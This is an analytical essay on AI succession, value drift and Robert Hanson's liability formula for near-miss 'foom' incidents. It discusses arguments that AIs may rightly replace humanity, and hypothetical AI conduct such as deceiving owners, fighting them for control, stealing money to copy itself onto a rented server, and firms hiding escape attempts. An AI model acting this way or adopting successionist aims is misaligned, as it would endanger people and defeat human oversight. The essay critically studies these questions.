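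Steering the values of future people can be wrong even if it doesn't wrong the people it creates. If a government secretly arranged for fertility clinics to implant only embryos likely to grow into obedient adults, it would not have altered any of the children, and they might be content. Most people would still object to the deception of the parents and to the power the government had given itself.

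### The case against control

According to bgarfinkel, no one has ever controlled the human future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how farming could spread without anyone choosing it. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it. The losers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have voted against the change, given the chance.

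Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks three things could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation between many states, or weapons and defences that let each community ignore its rivals. If none of them comes about, it is hard to see how people could choose the world's direction. If each has a 30% chance, given that the ones before it have failed to appear, the chance that none appears is 0.7³, or about 34%. To bring that below 5%, each would need a chance of more than 63%.

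This history makes "losing control of the future" to AI a confusing way to describe the danger, and bgarfinkel suggests clearer worries. One is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. He compares this to the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have at least as much influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

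However, people's past failure to control something does not show that they should not try. Smallpox went uncontrolled for thousands of years before people eradicated it. A reply to bgarfinkel's post raised the possibility that AI will take control one way or another, in which case its arrival would be humanity's first and last chance to choose.

Assadi gives reasons to think AI could make such a choice possible. Unlike people, AIs need not die and hand over to successors who disagree with them. They could also store complicated values without errors, and go back to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted.

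The same abilities would make mistakes permanent. If Athens had had such machines in 350 BC, it could have kept slavery forever, and Aristotle would never have had the chance to learn that he was wrong. Hanson similarly told Grace that he expects it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had waited twenty years to think about it first, because people learn about most things by making and using them.

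Hanson told Mowshowitz that controlling our descendants' values would also require some form of global governance, which the world has little experience of and which he thinks has enormous perils. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but said he would accept those perils to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good. In *This time is always different*, a post from about mid-2026, Hanson calls the powers needed to enforce a global pause on AI "scary huge". He adds that no committee has ever held up a big change until it judged the change good and then allowed it. In his account, committees keep blocking until outside forces stop them.

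Japan fits that pattern. In the 1630s its rulers forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and the country stayed largely closed until American warships arrived in 1853. But a reader of Hanson's post objected that the evidence on blocked changes comes from particular regions, while a pause on AI would be global. Japan suffered partly because other countries advanced without it, and a global pause would avoid that harm. However, if a worldwide ban turned out to be a mistake, no outsider could show people what they were missing or force them to change, as the Americans did in Japan.

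### "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI"

In a post with this title, published on 25 May 2023, Hanson asks readers to imagine a future in which people have somehow permanently prevented any AI that might take control.

He had described such a future to Grace, in which people coordinate across the world to stop any technology that might lead somewhere strange. They cannot let colonists leave for another star, because nobody could control the colonists' descendants. So humanity stays in the solar system and slowly decays. Hanson would rather have a civilisation that fills the nearest million galaxies for at least a billion years, even though its members would have very different values from ours.

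Lantz notices that both sides fear the world entering a state it can never leave. People who expect doom fear that AI will cause this, and Hanson fears that a worldwide ban on change will.

The loss Hanson describes would come from preventing AI permanently, not from delaying it. Twenty years is one fifty-millionth of a billion years, so a delay that long would be worthwhile if it made the good outcome even slightly more likely. When Grace asked about delaying change to gain more control over future values, Hanson thought it unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He also expects people to learn little about AI during a pause and doubts that a pause would ever end. If he is wrong about either, the galaxies at stake in his argument become a reason for caution.

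### Hanson on cultural drift

Since 2024, Hanson has written often about a danger he calls cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blogger's summary of his view, gives three causes. The world has far fewer distinct cultures than it once had. Activists and competition for status among elites now drive much cultural change. Bad cultures seldom die out, so there is little selection for good ones. The clearest symptom is falling birth rates. Hanson predicts that population will shrink, that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and that our civilisation will fall, as Rome's did.

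Hanson never claimed that all change is good, though this sounds like the fear of change he criticised in 2023. He judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself and spread, so descendants with strange values who fill the galaxy count as a success, and people who share our values but stop having children count as a failure. In 2023 he told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be well adapted to their circumstances. He has since become much gloomier about the next few centuries but still applies the same standard.

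Hanson now also sees AI as a possible cure for cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he writes that most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life but seem willing to let it control AIs. Competition between AIs might then be strong enough to end the drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying them to human culture.

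A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans. Hanson's 2026 post contains a partial answer. He expects AIs to win their conflicts with us but also to inherit some respect for their ancestors, and he writes that their killing us is "hardly something to expect". When another reader said that evolution was full of such cases, Hanson replied that expecting an event means giving it a probability above 50%. That is a fair use of the word, but it would allow a 40% chance of extinction, and most people would want to know whether the chance was closer to 40% or 1% before releasing the AIs.

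Some of what Hanson now proposes is harder to reconcile with what he told Grace in 2023, that reducing the risk of descendants forgetting what we care about was neither feasible nor fair. In *The end of culture*, he lists three things that would fix cultural drift: learning to manage cultures, governing more competently, and changing our values so that people care more about adaptation. For small groups, he suggests betting markets that forecast how well each will do, with leaders rewarded or dismissed according to the forecasts. For large groups, he suggests getting people to care about reaching certain goals sooner, such as having a million people living in space. He could answer that he wants many groups to steer themselves and compete, with no single body steering everyone. But this does not cover his third fix, because a campaign to make people care about space settlement is an attempt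 to shape what their successors value, towards a goal that Hanson favours.

Critics have also asked whose standard he is using. A commenter in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* pointed out that we think losing our culture would be bad because we value what it preserves, and that valuing those things is part of belonging to it. Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent a Christian one from replacing it, but Christians did not. If the small religious groups with high birth rates inherit the Earth, they will be our descendants too, and they will certainly have adapted. Hanson can reply that they might never reach the stars and so would leave fewer descendants in the end, but most people do not care how many descendants they will have in a billion years, so this value is contestable too.

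Hanson argues that people should be wary of blocking AI because regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. But he also writes in his 2026 post that too many big cultural changes, and the other changes that caused them, are making the world go bad. If some of the changes that went ahead did serious harm, the record of allowing change is less encouraging than his argument needs. He answers that he sees little hope of slowing change overall and little reason to block a few changes at random, but those who want to pause AI do not think they chose it at random.

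### Accept, limit or control

Accepting value drift unconditionally makes sense for someone whose main loyalty is to a lineage, whatever it becomes. Hanson comes close to this view. When Mowshowitz asked how bad the future would have to be for him to wish that nobody had built AI, Hanson answered that he would have to prefer a future in which humanity lived for some further number of years and then died out. Other people can accept drift only if they expect to approve of the result on reflection, or if they think any attempt at control would be worse.

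A less demanding policy is to limit what our successors may do without controlling their values. Hanson told Aaronson that someone moving to a foreign country asks whether its laws are stable and protect property, not whether the people share their values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s would have been wise to look at the culture as well as the laws. Hanson cited corporations, which he thinks behave well because of law and competition. Aaronson said it matters that corporations consist of people whom others can blame, and Hanson thought the law could hold AIs responsible in the same way.

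Aaronson's example shows a weakness in this policy. Germany's laws protected its Jewish citizens until a government that wanted to persecute them came to power and changed the laws. Limits on conduct last only while the people or AIs who enforce them want to keep them, so even this policy requires passing on one value, respect for the limits. The policy also does nothing to prevent a future that is lawful but empty. But it doesn't require agreement about which values are best, and it protects people alive now.

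Fixing the values of all successors forever is much harder to defend. It would need the worldwide power that Hanson fears and would make today's errors permanent, so it could be worth doing only if the alternative were almost certainly a disaster. Carlsmith points out that control need not go so far, because people can try to avoid a worthless future and still leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. West Germany's 1949 constitution did something similar. It let later parliaments amend most of it, but forbade any amendment that would weaken the protection of human dignity or abolish democracy.

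## The view that AI may rightly succeed humanity

Some people would do more than put up with strange successors. They think it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humans as the main agents in the world, a view that critics and some supporters call successionism. The word covers four different claims:

1. AIs will succeed humanity.
2. Letting them do so would be permissible.
3. It would be good if they did.
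4. We ought to hasten it.

Predicting that AI will succeed humanity is different from endorsing it, though people often move from one to the other. A doctor who predicts a death is not recommending it. Thinking that succession would make the world better is also different from thinking it permissible. A man may think the local hospital would make better use of his neighbour's money than she does without thinking that anyone may take it. And someone who would welcome AI successors may still want them to arrive slowly, because a rushed handover is more likely to produce the wrong ones.

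### Who claims what

Hinton thinks AI will probably succeed humanity, but he does not argue that it should. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said his best guess was that AIs "will take over" and that humanity was probably a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, but that he hoped he was wrong.

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for all of humanity or can decide how the whole world is run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will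 not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AIs, or humans enhanced by technology, will take over.

The step about power is the weakest. The cleverest people do not usually run governments today, although they are much closer to everyone else in intelligence than a superintelligence would be. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that succession will happen. Ageing is inevitable too, and few people welcome it for that reason. Sutton also makes a separate moral argument. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that people should not resist their rise. In a 2023 talk, he urged his audience to prepare for succession.

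Moravec also thought the change would be good. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him calling future machines "ourselves in more potent form". In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out when people could no longer contribute. But he had also proposed keeping robots on Earth under human law and sending dangerous ones into space, so he did not endorse every kind of takeover.

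Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) repeats a Business Insider report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 because Musk preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. If the report is right, Page thought it was a prejudice to prefer humans as such, which is close to Hanson's charge of othering. But a remark in an argument at a party is weak evidence that Page wanted AIs to replace humans.

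Others do want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded a movement with that aim, effective accelerationism, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes further in *After The Humans Are Gone*, arguing that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be to build intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction".

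Hanson wants humans to survive. In Quillette he asks people to free their AI descendants to adapt and to choose what they become. He thinks this would cost little, because he expects AIs to earn barely more than they cost to run. If an AI earns $1.00 an hour and uses 98 cents' worth of hardware and power, freeing it would cost its owner two cents an hour, while the owners of the hardware and power station would still collect their 98 cents. Humans could therefore live well by owning such assets, and they would avoid a slave revolt that might kill many people and permanently damage relations with AIs.

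Hanson also expects AIs to gradually become richer than humans, for example because they are more patient, until humans are no longer central to running civilisation. He writes in Quillette that many critics would call this unacceptable even if AIs earned their positions under the rules that now decide which humans run things. He considers it permissible and says no human has to die for it. However, he also says that almost everyone today owns little of what AIs need, so most people's comfort would depend on the insurance he proposes or on charity.

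### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a full argument that humanity should arrange its own extinction. It can be set out in six premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that share every morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
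3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans, and use fewer resources.
4. Resources are finite, so those that sustain humans are not available for beings with better lives.
5. We should make life much better for later generations when that costs us relatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
6. A gradual, voluntary replacement would cost present people comparatively little.
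7. So, once such beings are possible, we should let them replace us.

Shiller calls the fifth premise the Future Beneficence Principle. To defend it, he supposes that a government can burn cheap coal or pay for clean power. Its choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so entirely different people will be alive in two hundred years depending on which it chooses. The coal will not have made the people in the hotter world worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most of us still think it would be wrong to burn the coal. Shiller concludes that it must be wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, he sees no good reason to forbid lowering future well-being without also asking people to raise it. He adds that most important policies do some harm in the distant future, so nobody could justify them unless future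 benefits also counted.

The coal case shows that future people matter even when their identities depend on us, but applying this principle to a choice between humans and something else is a bigger step. Shiller compares it with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents should choose whichever of their possible children is likely to have the best life. Parents who do this still have a child, whereas Shiller asks them to go without one so that better beings can use the resources. Shiller replies that it makes no moral difference whether a child is made of silicon or comes from its parents' bodies.

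Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would shrink with each generation, without force or suicide and without barring anyone from having children. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to a handful after about thirty generations, or nine hundred years. Every community would have to keep making this choice for all that time. A single religious group with large families could prevent extinction, and Shiller gives nobody the right to stop it. He would also allow small communities of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. In practice, then, the voluntary version is a case for a much smaller humanity.

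The sixth premise is also weaker than it looks. Many people badly want grandchildren, and care whether anyone will remember them or carry on their work. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. The legal scholar John Danaher gives him some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But they could do that while living alongside our grandchildren, so his argument gives no reason to replace the grandchildren.

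One of three objections Shiller considers is that imperfection makes life better, since an achievement means more if you might have failed. He answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever amount of difficulty is best for them, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value their savings more.

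Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolution did not design for repair, and even perfect humans would need a lot of land and food. People who hope to merge with AIs face a similar difficulty. Astral Codex Ten points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a strong human with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

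The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that humans have greatly damaged the diversity of nature.

He accepts that some readers will treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that we can ever know an artificial mind is conscious, argue that humans have something irreplaceable, or deny that we owe much to future generations. He considers the doubt about consciousness very reasonable but warns that better science could remove it.

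A fourth way to resist Shiller's argument is to reject its premise that designers will find it fairly easy to leave human vices out of AIs. In the experiments described above, training a model to write insecure code or to cheat on programming tasks also produced unintended hostility and sabotage. Shiller's argument assumes that makers choose the character of their AIs, so it gives no support for handing the world to AIs whose character their makers can't control.

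### What an heir would have to be like

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants to call some machines "worthy successors". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a worthy successor as something with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. In his talks he also stresses consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means a thing's power to keep developing itself and creating new kinds of experience. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asks why we shouldn't let something else carry the flame if it could carry it further.

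The word "subsequently" wrongly suggests that moral value follows from capability and staying power. Bacteria have survived for billions of years and a chess program plays chess better than any human, but neither fact gives them a claim on the future. Faggella therefore needs consciousness as a separate condition.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a more detailed list of conditions. He would be more willing to accept AIs that were conscious, were many distinct individuals, cared about art, science and philosophy for their own sake, and did not take over by force. Erik Hoel asks in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. His test rules out successors who know nothing like love or rivalry. It would also exclude beings whose lives were excellent but quite different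 from ours, and Hoel would regard their world as a horror.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes conditions that people could check before letting AIs make most important decisions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. The AIs should be skilled at moral philosophy and ready to revise their values, and their preferences should be stable unless they have a good reason to change them. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and first do well at smaller tasks, such as running a company.

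Suppose a trillion AIs feel mildly contented all the time, but never make a joke or a discovery, or wonder whether they could live better. If each of their lives has a value of 1, they have ten times the total well-being of a billion people whose lives each have a value of 100. The AI civilisation is therefore better if only total well-being counts. But some philosophers think an extra life makes the world better only if its value is above a certain level. If that level is 5, each AI makes the world worse by 4, so the AI civilisation scores minus four trillion, while the people score 95 billion. Bentham's Bulldog uses this disagreement to show how much could depend on getting the theory right. The AIs would be very poor judges of the theory, because they no longer ask such questions. Shiller would also hesitate to favour the AIs, since he grants that filling the world with identical beings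 would lose something of value.

Shiller would not count AIs that feel nothing as replacements, even if they proved theorems, built telescopes the size of planets and composed symphonies, because no one would be enjoying a better life. Alexander thinks the loss of all consciousness might be a total loss. The British astronomer Martin Rees makes consciousness the test in an interview that Faggella, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, introduces as part of a series on worthy successors. But nobody knows how to apply this test. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so a civilisation could hand over the world to AIs and never learn that they were not conscious.

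*Superhuman Moral Standing*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a common assumption that humans have full moral standing, so no being could have more. If that is wrong, AIs could have higher standing than humans, for example by having far more of whatever gives humans theirs, such as the capacity for pleasure. Faggella seems to believe something like this, since Kulveit quotes him describing a kind of being that is above man as man is above rodents. Someone who rejects the idea of higher standing can still think that a vast number of happy AIs would matter a great deal, but not that any one of them could take priority over a human.

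### Having a good life and wanting good things

In 2018, Christiano described and rejected the intuition that "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply, quotes this description. Christiano thought people were picturing AIs as the children they raise, but that they could equally well picture them as the corporations they create. An automated soft-drinks company that spread through the galaxy, still pursuing something like profit, would be as much our creation as any child.

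Christiano also separated two questions that Shiller and Faggella tend to treat together, whether an AI can have a good or bad life and whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. If a single, blissfully happy AI wanted only to turn planets into ball bearings, its happiness would count for something, but it would matter much more that the AI would fill the galaxy with ball bearings. Christiano thought an AI's aims mattered far more than its experiences because, over the long run, its aims determine what everything else is like.

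The reply to him argues that people underrate unaligned AIs because they picture a machine that wants only paperclips. It adds that unaligned AIs might well be conscious too. That is a fair point about whether they could have good lives, but it does not show that they would want anything worth having.

Christiano thought an unaligned AI could be a good successor in some cases. In his deliberately implausible example, developers run a simulated Earth until intelligent creatures evolve and build a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. The developers then show the creatures the real world and hand it to them. Since the creatures run on computers, they would be hard to wipe out and could think fast enough to keep up with any AIs they built. Nobody has given them human values, but Christiano found the golden rule a compelling reason to be generous to them, because we would want the same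 in their position. One reader added that we should check whether they would be as careful in choosing their own heirs, since a civilisation that would pass the world to anyone would be no better than a random choice.

Even so, he thought developers should prefer to build an aligned AI. An aligned AI would let people take their time and still hand over the world later, whereas nobody could take it back from a successor that turned out badly. He saw building a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proved too hard. A supporter of Shiller's argument can accept all of this, because a century's delay matters little if the better lives might then last for millions of years.

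### The rights of people already alive

In 1882 a New York teenager, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and might have changed his will. The will was valid, but in 1889 the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, regardless of whether he would have made a good farmer.

The same objection applies to an AI civilisation that is conscious, happy, creative and kind to its own members, but kills every human to take over. Alexander compares this with an advanced alien fleet that plans to wipe us out for Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back, and that this would be no more bigoted than Native Americans not wanting English colonists to kill them. He gives two reasons. First, beings who wanted to exterminate us would be less admirable than they thought. Second, people have rights to life, liberty and property, which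 would still hold even if the killers were admirable in every other way.

Some successionists accept this. Shiller excludes force, and Hanson wants humans and AIs to live under shared laws. Bentham's Bulldog defends a peaceful handover in which AIs receive votes and eventually outnumber human voters, much as each generation hands power to the next. But unlike a human generation, AI voters could all get their values from one company. A developer that ran ten billion copies of one model would have trained more voters than there are people on Earth.

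Bentham's Bulldog also replies to the complaint that humans would lose their say, arguing that the future might contain billions of times more minds than there are humans, so the quality of decisions could matter more than who makes them. This reasoning is dangerous without a limit, because if the number of future minds can override eight billion people's votes, it could also override their lives, since eight billion deaths would be a tiny fraction of that number. The blogger does not propose this, and instead suggests a bargain in which humans would keep control of the resources near Earth while AIs used distant space to create as much value as possible. Such a bargain respects existing people only if they can refuse it and the AIs will keep to it.

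### How many people hold the view

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

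Vox concludes that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. The symposium shows that some people in important jobs take it seriously. But guests at an event about replacing humanity are not a fair sample of AI researchers, and some of them wanted humans to enhance themselves instead. Faggella's remark to Carson implies he thinks most Americans would side with Carson.

Kulveit tries to explain why the idea might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is uncomfortable, so ideas that relieve it spread more easily. Successionism relieves it by presenting the catastrophe as progress and the engineer as a hero. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt such ideas to be strongest among the people closest to the work.

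This may be true of some engineers, but Kulveit offers no measurements, and Moravec was making the argument in the 1980s, when hardly anyone felt guilty about building AI. Kulveit could answer that people put old ideas to new uses when circumstances change. But a comforting belief can still be true, and people who warn of catastrophe also get to see themselves as heroes.

His brief objections to successionism itself do not depend on the psychology. He thinks humans, individually and collectively, could still become much wiser, so any decision to hand over the world should wait for wiser people. Most people want their children to inherit the world, so the main ways to replace humanity are force and trickery. He also thinks successionists defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession happens by default will be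 good. The researcher at the symposium needed the stronger claim, but the only support they gave for it was that AIs had read our books.

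## Hanson's liability rule for runaway AI

Hanson wrote *Foom Liability* hoping that people who disagree about whether AIs would make good heirs, or about how likely foom is, might still agree on who should pay when an AI hurts someone. He wanted a "robust" policy, meaning one that would raise total welfare across a wide range of assumptions about the risk.

Because the foom scenario is so specific, Hanson thinks that for every case that ended in extinction, there would plausibly be many similar ones that stopped short. An AI might try and fail to hide its plans or to take control of itself from its owners, or it might succeed at both but lack the abilities to do damage on a world scale. The argument depends on these smaller disasters coming first, because nobody can sue after extinction. If AI owners expected to pay heavily for smaller disasters, and more heavily the closer a case came to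 foom, they would try to prevent them, and Hanson expects those efforts to help prevent the worst case too.

### Strict liability, extra damages and insurance

When a reader asked what would count as a near miss, Hanson answered that it is any event in which one party hurts another despite a duty to avoid it, an AI mediates the harm, and at least one of eight listed conditions is present. So the owner of an AI that tried to escape but hurt nobody would owe no damages.

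Hanson wants strict liability because courts cannot easily judge how much care is enough to prevent foom. Another reader objected that the law applies strict liability to dangerous activities, not unfamiliar ones. Courts usually look for both. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes the legal category of "abnormally dangerous" activities as uncommon ones that can create large risks for others even when those involved are careful. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because strict liability generally controls risk better than negligence does. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for strict liability, the case for it would weaken as people got used to AI, even if AI became more dangerous.

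The extra damages make up for harms that never lead to a penalty, and compulsory insurance ensures that the damages can be paid. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and the American insurance industry, recommends a similar combination: strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. So people can favor the combination without ever having thought about foom. Hanson's own contribution is a formula for the damages.

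### The formula

The owner of the AI would owe

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

where D is the total damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose in advance. M is a sum of money greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It was acting as an agent.
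3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owners were negligent in monitoring it.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Unlike Hanson's description of foom, this list includes theft and leaves out the secret breakthrough and the gains over many orders of magnitude. The change makes sense for a rule about failed attempts. Investigators can look for evidence of theft afterwards, but if an AI had made enormous gains, there might be no court left to hear the case.

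Suppose an AI does $10 million of harm and lawmakers have set M at $1 million, so that M + H is $11 million. The damages then depend on F and on the number of conditions:

| Conditions (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 million | $16.5 million |
| 3 | $88 million | about $37 million |
| 5 | $352 million | about $84 million |
| 8 | about $2.8 billion | about $282 million |

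At F = 2, an owner who prevents one condition halves the bill. In the case with three conditions, if one was negligent monitoring, proper monitoring would have saved the owner $44 million. Even a careful owner must pay something, but less than a careless one would. A reader pointed out that bankruptcy limits what any company can lose, so raising the bill beyond that limit adds no deterrence. The rule therefore needs compulsory insurance.

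Under Hanson's definition, nobody owes anything until an AI has hurt someone, though another reader thought M should be zero because otherwise everyone would owe money before doing anything. M matters when the harm is small but the danger was great. For example, an AI might deceive its owners, steal $500 from a stranger's account to rent a server, and copy itself there before anyone notices. If seven conditions apply and F is 2, the owner would owe $64,000 without M and about $128 million with M at $1 million.

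### The cost if foom is unlikely

Hanson expects his rule to cost little if foom is unlikely. The reader who questioned his account of the law disagreed, because he thought strict liability for unfamiliar things would amount to a tax on innovations, such as the first building made with prestressed concrete. He also expected the rule to stay in force after the novelty wore off, because the public rarely likes penalties on big corporations to become less certain. The reply is clearly Hanson's, because it refers to near misses "as I've defined them". He argued that if such events are rare, lawsuits will be rare too, and the rule will have only a modest effect on the industry.

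The cases this rule covers may not be rare, because Hanson's definition is very broad. One condition is enough, and many ordinary AI products now meet two, since they act as agents and can do a wide range of tasks. Suppose an AI office assistant deletes a small company's records and does $10,000 of damage. This is nothing like foom, but with two conditions met, M at $1 million and F at 2, the owner would owe just over $4 million. If M were only $1,000, the owner would owe $44,000, but the AI that stole $500 and copied itself would cost its owner only $192,000. Lawmakers could avoid this choice by applying the formula only when three or four conditions were present, or by not counting the two that describe ordinary products.

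The same reader argued that the rule doesn't keep policy independent of anyone's estimate of the risk, because it penalises AI more than other software based on some people's fears. He is right that the estimates still matter. Someone who thinks foom is almost impossible will want M near zero and F barely above one, while someone who expects it will want both to be high. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability works without prior agreement about the size of a risk, because what developers owe depends on the injuries people actually suffer. That is true of compensation, but somebody still has to choose M and F beforehand.

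However, people can compromise on a number more easily than on a ban. In the example with $10 million of harm and all eight conditions, one side might want F at 1.1, which makes the bill about $24 million, and the other might want 2, which makes it $2.8 billion. They could settle on 1.5, for a bill of $282 million. Hanson hoped that if people agreed on the general policy, they would only have to argue about M and F.

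The rule could also discourage work that benefits people who do not pay for it. Filan, in *Why I like AI doom liability*, supports Hanson's general approach but worries about its effect on developers who give their AI models away. Others can use these models and study them to make AI safer, but the developer earns nothing from it. If developers must pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit, they will do too little of this work. Filan thinks that without changes the rule would probably make it uneconomic to release the most advanced models openly, and he knows of no principled way to deal with this.

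It is also unfair to hold a developer responsible for everything its customers do. In *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI* (2023), Krishnan answered Hanson's call for liability laws with the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that the law does not usually make publishers pay when criminals use dangerous information from books and maps. This objection is stronger against liability for all harms than against Hanson's formula, because a chatbot that answers a burglar's question about locks is not deceiving its owners or fighting them for control. For other cases, Wentworth's *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023) suggests a useful test, putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer can usually prevent an AI from stealing at lower cost than its potential victims can.

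### Counting the conditions

The formula raises the stakes of disputes about the facts. In the case with $10 million of harm and F at 2, meeting eight conditions instead of seven adds $1.4 billion to the damages. A court might have to decide whether an AI's values had changed "greatly" with that much money depending on the answer.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would do so by much, because an AI may be only partly self-improving and the formula has no obvious way to handle that. He also finds the formula fairly arbitrary and does not see why every condition should count equally.

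Two of these problems have simple remedies. N could be a fraction, so that a half-met condition counts as half. In the same example, two and a half conditions would make the bill about $62 million. Each condition could also have its own multiplier, such as 1.1 for a wide range of tasks and 5 for fighting the owners. But a jury would then have to judge how fully each condition was met, which would restore some of the discretion that Hanson wanted to remove.

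Weil would rather estimate how much harm the developer risked, though he admits this is hard. Filan, his interviewer, suggested looking for a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers. Weil thought this would be very valuable. He said legislators could require juries to use such a formula but judges would be unlikely to do so on their own, so Hanson's version would almost certainly need a new law.

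Owners would also have a strong reason to split one case into several. A reader imagined an AI that quickly buys property in Los Angeles during a market panic, while contaminated water in Seattle drives residents to other cities. One AI may have caused both events, or several may have worked together, and the events may involve different conditions. If the victims claimed that the events were one plan, the owner would respond that they were separate and happened at about the same time.

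Suppose a case involves $10 million of harm and meets three conditions, with F at 2. As a single case, it costs the owner $88 million. If the owner's lawyers can split it into three cases, each with one condition and a third of the harm, the total falls to $26 million. Splitting a case with eight conditions into eight cases in the same way cuts the total from $2.8 billion to $36 million. The reader added that clever AIs might learn to divide the work among themselves so that no single AI met many conditions. Hanson does not seem to have answered this. A law could count every condition met by one owner's AIs in a connected series of events, but the lawyers would then argue about which events were connected.

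### Hidden incidents

A reader pointed out that if a firm caught its AI trying to escape in order to hack the military, the threat of huge damages would give it good reason to tell nobody, although this is the kind of incident the rest of the world most needs to hear about. The reply, which seems to be Hanson's, was that firms want to avoid undetected near misses partly because they want to avoid detected ones, which could cost them heavily. This gives firms a good reason to try to prevent incidents, but a firm that has had one still has a reason to hide it.

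Someone else suggested that an employee could bet that the firm's share price would fall and then leak the information. The reply was that this would be good. It may be, but the employee might be breaking insider trading law, and many AI companies have no publicly traded shares. Another reader preferred Hanson's older idea of bounties, which reward private people for exposing wrongdoing. A law that reduced damages for firms that reported incidents promptly would also help.

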